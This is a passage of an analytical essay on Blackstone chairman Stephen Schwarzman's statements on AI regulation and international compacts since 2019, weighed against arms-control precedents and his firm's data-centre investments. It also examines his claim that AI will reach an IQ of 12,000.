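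So the op-ed very probably grew out of his remarks for the conference, or both came from one draft. But the magazine version ends with his hope that conferences will help to put the principles forward and apply them early, while the op-ed ends with a call for "common governance structures" to apply them. He proposes a compact and international law only in the op-ed. He may have added these proposals for the newspaper, or the magazine may have left them out.

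### From principles to law

Schwarzman wrote that principles were not enough. He wanted countries to make firm commitments to one another and eventually to adopt "international laws with consequences for violation". This went further than his 2019 op-ed, which had asked for rules without suggesting that anyone should enforce them. He did not say what the consequences would be, who would impose them, or whether they would apply to companies or countries.

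Schwarzman cited arms control as his precedent, writing that agreement on global standards for nuclear and biological weapons "has made the world a safer place". But the nuclear and biological agreements work very differently, and a law with consequences depends heavily on whether anyone can tell when a country breaks it.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Its inspectors measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with what the government has declared. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council. The system has had serious failures. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a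 bomb three years later. Even so, a cheating country has to hide large plants and scarce materials from inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors or verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose the commercial secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. AI companies would object to inspections for the same reason.

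An AI agreement could resemble either treaty, depending on what it tried to control. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, and few companies can make those chips. Inspectors could find the data centres and count the chips, much as they count centrifuges in a uranium plant. Some of those data centres would now belong to Blackstone. Inspectors would find it harder to establish what the chips were doing, since the same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A finished model is a file that people can copy and run elsewhere, which makes it more like a germ culture than a tonne of uranium. Autonomous weapons may be the hardest case, because a drone can look the same whether a person or software approves each strike.

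Most of what Schwarzman proposed would be as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons. An inspector would need access to a system and the company's data to check whether the system is fair or respects privacy, because counting chips would not show either. The nuclear precedent best supports an agreement to limit or monitor the largest training projects, which he did not suggest.

He might have put more emphasis on another part of the nuclear treaty, which promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb. His plan to share advances in healthcare and education could similarly give countries that are behind in AI a reason to accept the rules.

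The countries that lead in AI are a bigger problem. The nuclear treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep their weapons, and all five can veto action by the Security Council. An AI law would have to bind the United States and China, the two countries best able to block its enforcement.

Timing is another difficulty. Fu Ying (2020), a former Chinese vice foreign minister, raised it at a forum in Beijing in November 2019, where Henry Kissinger and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also spoke. She pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted some restraint only after crises that threatened to destroy humanity, and asked whether the world needed a bigger crisis this time. Schwarzman wanted countries to agree early enough to avoid the harm, but the arms-control precedents he cited give limited reason to expect that.

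### Competition and cooperation

Eighteen months earlier, Schwarzman had told Washington Post readers that the United States must remain the lead player in AI. He may have been telling each country what it wanted to hear.

There is some evidence that he tailored his message to his audience. The China Daily op-ed does not name the United States or China, and it leaves out American leadership. Blackstone also had investments in China, and Caixin's *Blackstone CEO Discusses How to Bring Beijing and Washington Together* (2019) lists a large maker of flu medicine and a maker of orthopaedic implants among them.

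The newspaper had its own reasons to publish a prominent American who opposed an AI race. It has continued to publish similar arguments. For example, Dzodin (2025) praised a Chinese proposal for a global AI organisation in *Global cooperation key to regulating AI*.

Schwarzman also made the same case to Western readers. *The Real Reason Why Blackstone Is Courting The Pentagon* (Webb, 2020) quotes an op-ed he wrote for Yahoo Finance that July, and its call for international laws matches the China Daily text word for word. Webb's article is a polemic that presents the compact as the project of a small group of billionaires and political figures, but the quotations are useful even if one rejects her theory. Although Schwarzman flattered Chinese readers, he also described trade between the two countries as having been "extremely unbalanced" in an interview published a day after the op-ed, Caixin's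 *Blackstone CEO Explains Challenges and Opportunities of Investing During the Pandemic* (2020).

The other answer is that a country can compete on capability and cooperate on safety. The United States and the Soviet Union did this when they negotiated limits on weapons they were both still improving. Schmidt held a similar pair of views on AI. In October 2019 he urged cooperation with Chinese scientists, according to VentureBeat's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns against overregulation of AI* (2019). The following July he warned that the United States could fall behind China, according to Uberti's *Ex-Google Boss Says Artificial Intelligence Will Be Key to U.S. National Security* (2020).

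This works well for safety measures that don't make either rival fall behind, such as telling each other about accidents or agreeing on how to test a medical system, but badly for rules that slow a country down. At the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Tencent released a white paper arguing that early or excessive regulation could weaken a country's competitiveness in AI, and that lawmakers should take international competition into account. American companies have made the same argument about China. If both governments accept it, each will wait for the other to regulate first. A compact with penalties could in principle solve that problem, because both would take on the same burden at the same time.

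Schwarzman's positions are therefore compatible, but he emphasised different ones for different readers and did not say which should take priority if they conflicted. He had told the Business Roundtable that if Americans wanted to shape how new technologies affected them, they "must be leaders in their development and ethical introduction". On that view, the leading country has the most influence over the rules, but in a compact it would have to negotiate them with its main competitor.

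### International rules in 2026

Countries have since written many more principles but very little law that binds the leading AI powers. The closest thing to what Schwarzman asked for is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and legally binds the countries that ratify it. But it does not cover national defence, it sets no international penalties, and China took no part in negotiating it.

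Governments adopted a Global Digital Compact at the United Nations the same month. The day before the vote, participants at an event discussed how to base AI governance on human rights and share the benefits of digital technology more widely, according to Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024). The compact is not legally binding, but it led the General Assembly in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can make rules, though the panel could give countries a common account of the risks, which they would need before agreeing on limits. Schwarzman was still calling for a supranational body in 2024.

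China has taken up the language of cooperation most visibly. Premier Li Qiang proposed the global AI organisation in July 2025, at the same annual conference in Shanghai. A year later, President Xi Jinping used the event to set out four principles, including open-source collaboration and keeping AI under human control, according to Voice of Nigeria's *Xi Jinping Outlines Four Principles for Global AI Development* (2026).

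Governments have come closest to negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, one of the areas Schwarzman named in 2020. On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a meeting in Geneva by pledging to hold further talks, meant to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves the question open, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, published on a law professor's website, Ziegler (2026) notes that the 128 member countries could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations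 and that the talks will continue until 2028.

One country could do this because the convention's members decide by consensus. Countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. That treaty greatly reduced the trade in landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

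## 2022 to 2026: his statements since ChatGPT, and Blackstone's stake in AI

Two years after proposing a global compact, Schwarzman was working behind the scenes for the CHIPS and Science Act. The American law, passed in August 2022, subsidised computer-chip factories and authorised more than $80 billion for the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much of the country's basic research. The Wall Street Journal profile that Blackstone reposted gives no details of this work, so it is hard to tell how much difference he made.

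The act went some way towards the "massive government investment" he had asked for in 2018, but for 2024 Congress gave the foundation only about $9 billion of the roughly $15.6 billion the act had authorised. The act was also more a victory for the competitiveness argument than for responsible AI, since it set no rules for the companies that build AI systems.

### An international auditor

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following August, Schwarzman told CNBC (2023) that he eventually expected "some type of global regulation" under a supranational institution that could audit developers and make sure their work was safe. He compared it to the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization, but with more of a "financial and auditing function". He presented this as a forecast, though he clearly liked the idea.

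Financial auditing is a better model for AI inspection than the WTO, which settles disputes between governments, or the WHO, which depends heavily on what governments choose to report. Auditing works, when it does, because the law requires companies to open their books and accountants broadly agree on what the books should contain. An AI auditor would need a legal right to examine models before release, agreed tests, and someone with the power to stop the release of a model that failed. Schwarzman now proposed inspectors but didn't mention the penalties he had asked for in 2020, when his call for international laws didn't include inspectors.

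He also thought the big technology companies were "pushing regulation because they really don't want bad things to happen". He was half right, since a company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose rules that would cost it money. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged the US Senate to require licenses for the most capable models, but OpenAI had also lobbied European officials to loosen parts of the EU's AI Act.

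The interviewer asked whether China would flout the rules. Schwarzman said this was hard to predict, but that the Chinese were very concerned about AI because they don't have an open society, and that this concern might create an opening for cooperation. He conceded that this could be "a bit of a Pollyanna view". As he argued it, it probably was, because a government that worries about what chatbots tell its citizens wants control over political speech, and an international safety auditor would not help it with that.

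In the same interview, he described telling the heads of Blackstone's 100 largest companies that moving first on AI brings an advantage. This is normal advice from an owner, but it also encourages companies to race each other as countries do, and leaves them less time to ask, as his 2019 op-ed did, whether they should use AI in a given situation at all.

He was more specific about the dangers at a conference in Miami in February 2024. Beltran reported him as saying that criminals are generally not very bright, but AI makes them less stupid, and "that's a problem for the rest of us". He also worried about rogue states. The drones in Ukraine made him think of a "sci-fi war of machines", and he asked how anyone would interfere with one. He brought up the supranational institution again and warned that major countries that stayed outside it could "make a real mess elsewhere".

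The point about criminals is good, and he had not made it in his earlier op-eds. Lack of skill has always protected the public from many people with bad intentions, and AI can supply the skill. An auditor could check whether a company's chatbot helps people commit fraud or break into computers. The auditor could do little about a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own machine, unless it had tested the model before the developer published it. Machine warfare would be even harder to audit, because armed forces are unlikely to show their weapons software to a foreign inspector.

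### The investor's warning in Shanghai

"AI can just rip your heart out once it gets developed," Schwarzman said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024. *AI Can Rip Hearts Out Once Developed, Blackstone Chairman Says* (Qian, 2024) shows that he was talking about businesses AI could ruin, not giving a general warning about the technology. "There'll be big winners, and there'll be losers," he said. Blackstone can't sell a whole company as quickly as a shareholder sells stock, so it has to judge what AI will do to that company over five or ten years.

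Blackstone had already acted on this. Martin Brand, its head of private equity in North America, turned down investments in a call-centre business and an education business because AI seemed likely to disrupt them, according to *How Blackstone Sprinted Ahead of Its Peers in AI* (Kandell, 2023). An investor can avoid the risk by not investing, but call-centre workers, the people Schwarzman had worried about in 2018 and 2019, have fewer options.

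In Shanghai, he also revised his case for universities. In 2018 he had said that higher education could solve AI's problems in ways that companies and governments could not. Now he said that universities were at a disadvantage because companies could afford the computing time. He wanted an alliance between the two that went beyond sponsoring a professor.

Schwarzman was right about the cost, but universities that depend on companies for computing power are less insulated from the market than he had claimed. Public money avoids that problem. The National Science Foundation had begun a pilot programme that January to give researchers access to computing. His work on the CHIPS and Science Act may therefore fit his original view of universities better than the alliance he proposed in Shanghai.

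### What he told the bankers

At a Federal Reserve conference for community banks in October 2025, the host, Oklahoma bank president Jill Castilla, asked Schwarzman how he expected labour to change as AI matures. He answered that much more than labour would change and listed benefits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Community Bank Conference* (2025). He said researchers might invent two or three times as many new drugs, and people anywhere could have a first-class education tailored to them. In 10 to 15 years, he said, intelligent robots might let rich countries manufacture at about the same cost as anywhere else. He estimated that spending on data centres and their equipment was already adding about 1 per cent to GDP.

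Schwarzman said that machines would do things people had been doing, "in some cases, more accurately, and way, way faster", but he presented this as good for efficiency and perhaps for government deficits. He did not mention retraining or the workers who might lose out, and he did not call for rules or safeguards.

That same month, at the opening of the Oxford centre, Schwarzman called the questions about AI more urgent than before, so his answers to Castilla do not show that he had stopped worrying. She asked mostly about growth, property and lending, and when she raised regulation, she was asking about private credit (loans from firms that are not banks) rather than AI. His silence about workers is harder to excuse, because her question was about them and he had often raised the subject himself.

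Schwarzman said Blackstone had started using AI a few years earlier to screen résumés, after finding that the smartest graduate of the best school was often the wrong choice for a particular job. Hiring software is a standard example of AI bias because it can learn to prefer applicants who resemble past employees. In 2019 he had wanted companies to keep bias out of their algorithms and work out when to disclose their use of AI, but he didn't tell this audience of employers how Blackstone did either.

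### An intelligence of 12,000

Schwarzman also told the bankers that human geniuses have IQs of 180 to 200, and that most experts expected AI to "have the intelligence of 12,000" within five or six years. He had said earlier in Miami that ChatGPT had the equivalent of an IQ of 180 to 200 when it came out, and that AI would reach 12,000 in three to four years.

The number has no meaning on the IQ scale. An IQ score ranks someone's test performance against that of other people the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and fit the other scores to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. On that curve, about one person in 20 million would reach 180, which is 5.3 standard deviations above average. About one in 76 billion would reach 200, and far fewer people than that are alive. Most tests stop at around 160 because too few people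 score above that level to compare.

A score of 12,000 would be 793 standard deviations above average. The formula gives odds of one in a number more than 136,000 digits long, but no population is large enough for anyone to hold that rank. IQ also has no true zero, so a score of 12,000 would not mean 67 times the intelligence of someone at 180. An older method, which produced many of the famous scores near 200, divided a child's mental age by his real age and multiplied by 100. By that method, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 12,000 would have a mental age of 1,200.

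His two versions also differ. He applied the IQ range of 180 to 200 to ChatGPT in 2024 and to human geniuses in 2025. The original ChatGPT often got simple arithmetic wrong, so the first comparison was poor even as a loose one. His predicted date moved from 2027 or 2028 in the Miami talk to 2030 or 2031 in the second. He named none of the experts. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the technology investor SoftBank, made a similar prediction in 2017, saying a computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years.

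Charitably, 12,000 means "far beyond any person". That is a serious forecast, and AI already outdoes experts at some work in mathematics and programming. But his conclusions are too mild for such a forecast. In Miami he said that a technology with this kind of impact "really is worthy of some thought". If he expects machines far more capable than any human by about 2031, whether people could still control them is more pressing than how many drugs they will help invent. Regulators also can't use a made-up number to decide when to act, since no test would show that a system had reached 12,000, or 6,000.

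### Two interviews in 2026

Schwarzman gave a stronger warning to the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2026. He said that people could not leave AI's harms to chance, because the technology would be "too powerful" for them to bear the results. This goes further than the usual balance of benefits and risks, because it implies that society might not be able to wait for the harm and repair it afterwards, as he had said governments did with the internet. It also supports testing AI systems before their release, which is roughly what his auditor would have done.

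In October he gave a long interview to Bloomberg Television's *Leaders with Francine Lacqua*. *黑石CEO揭秘AI投资转折点* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that he answered fears of an AI bubble by comparing AI with electricity. He said that Edison's light bulb needed a grid to be useful, that building one took about 40 years, and that nobody planning it had radio or television in mind. AI, he said, was at a similarly early stage. *馬雲11年前巴士上一席話 啟發黑石創辦人押注AI 斥百億美元布局數據中心* (2026), from Hong Kong's 星島頭條, reports that he also acknowledged that not every early investor would last.

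The comparison works for uses that nobody can foresee but is weaker on returns. Poles and copper wire last for decades, whereas AI chips can be out of date in a few years. Schwarzman had told the bankers that the building accounts for only 30 to 35 per cent of a data centre's cost, with chips and other equipment making up the rest. Most of the money therefore goes into equipment that may need replacing long before 40 years are up.

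Electricity is also a useful precedent for his older subject, responsible use. Early wiring caused fires, and American insurers and engineers agreed on a national safety code in 1897, fifteen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York. States began regulating electric utilities as monopolies about a decade later. The grid kept growing after these rules took effect.

### What Blackstone owns

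By the time of the Bloomberg interview, Blackstone had interests in nearly every part of the AI business. Its data centres were worth about $200 billion, according to Stenlund's *Blackstone går all in på AI* (2026), and 金融界 describes Blackstone as the largest commercial owner of data centres in the United States. It also holds shares in OpenAI and other AI laboratories, works with Google on cloud computing, arranges finance backed by Broadcom and Nvidia chips, and invests in power plants and cooling equipment. It founded Ode, a consultancy that brings AI into Blackstone's own companies, with partners including Anthropic and the private-equity firm Hellman & Friedman. The newsletter Wyde puts Blackstone's stake in Anthropic at about $1 billion but gives no source.

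Schwarzman has a large personal stake in Blackstone's AI investments. He owns roughly 20 per cent of the firm and took home $1.24 billion in 2025, mostly in dividends, according to Lake (2026), in *Stephen Schwarzman’s grandfather inspired the Blackstone billionaire’s philanthropy*. At that rate, he earns as much as he gave MIT in under four months.

### The conflict of interest

Someone with this much money in AI has a reason to prefer light regulation. A limit on the largest training projects would reduce demand for data centres, and a duty to compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI would cost the companies Blackstone owns. Schwarzman has proposed neither, but he has supported ethics teaching, public research money and an international institution that would take years to set up. None of these would cost Blackstone much soon, and more AI research would probably increase demand for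 computing.

The best reply is that his gifts and first warnings came before most of Blackstone's AI investments. Blackstone bought QTS, a large data-centre company, for $10 billion in 2021. In August 2023 it took a lead role in a $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and in September 2024 it agreed to buy AirTrunk, which runs data centres across Asia and the Pacific. Fortune's *Stephen Schwarzman* gives the AirTrunk deal's value as $24 billion, but that figure is in Australian dollars and equals about US$16 billion.

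| Date | Schwarzman's gifts and public positions | Blackstone's AI business |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | Hires its first data scientist |
| October 2018 | MIT gift | |
| January 2019 | Washington Post op-ed on AI ethics | |
| June 2019 | Oxford gift | |
| July 2020 | Proposal for a global compact | |
| 2021 | | Buys QTS |
| 2022 | Works for the CHIPS and Science Act | |
| August 2023 | Predicts a supranational auditor | Helps to finance CoreWeave |
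| February 2024 | Backs a supranational institution in Miami | |
| September 2024 | | Agrees to buy AirTrunk |

Blackstone had not yet bought its data centres when he made the gifts, so he can't have made them to protect that investment. But he may still have had a commercial interest in AI at the time. After the 2015 bus ride with Jack Ma he had Blackstone recruit a team of data scientists, as Kandell reports, and the same conversation led to both the philanthropy and the investments. The timing also doesn't defend what he did after 2021, because Blackstone already owned a large data-centre company when he worked for a law that subsidised chips and AI research.

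On the other hand, Schwarzman kept asking for international oversight after Blackstone bought QTS, even though an auditor with real powers could have slowed down QTS's customers. He was also open about the business, saying in the Miami talk that Blackstone was the world's biggest builder of data centres for AI.

Some restrictions could benefit Blackstone. Its president, Jon Gray, told clients in May 2026 that growing political opposition, along with shortages of power and equipment, would make data centres "incredibly valuable" once built (Blackstone, 2026). Opponents have already delayed some of the firm's projects, but a law that made new data centres hard to build would also protect the owners of existing ones from competition, and Blackstone owns more of them than almost anyone. Schwarzman's support for or opposition to a rule therefore doesn't prove whether he is acting out of self-interest.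 It is more useful to consider how much each proposal would cost Blackstone, which so far has usually been very little.

### The plan for a foundation

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported plans to make the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation one of the ten largest philanthropies in the country, with a focus on AI and education. The foundation had $65 million in assets in 2024. According to *Blackstone mogul warned of ‘urgent need’ for AI preparedness* (Lake, 2026), Schwarzman intends to leave it a "substantial majority" of his fortune when he dies, and it has hired an executive director to prepare for the growth. Bloomberg estimated his wealth at $47.8 billion at the time. If he left it nearly all of that, the foundation would be about as large as the Wellcome Trust, the British medical charity, which has $47 billion.

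American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. For a foundation of that size, this would be over $2 billion a year, more than six times his gift to MIT. "Focused on AI" could mean funding independent safety testing, help for the displaced workers he has talked about since 2018, or simply more AI research.

According to Wyde's summary, Inside Philanthropy criticised Schwarzman for announcing no major new AI commitment since 2019 despite his talk of an urgent need. The criticism is mostly fair, because although he has since added to his Oxford gift, most of the centre it funds is not about AI. But a donor may have good reason to wait, since money given in 2020 could easily have gone to problems that ChatGPT made obsolete.

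Waiting until death is harder to reconcile with his own forecasts. He told the bankers that AI would far surpass human geniuses by about 2031, and he told the Chronicle that the technology would be too powerful for society to live with the consequences of inaction. If he believes that, he should expect a grant for safety research or worker retraining to do much more good in the next five years than later, and he could pay for a large one from a single year's dividends.
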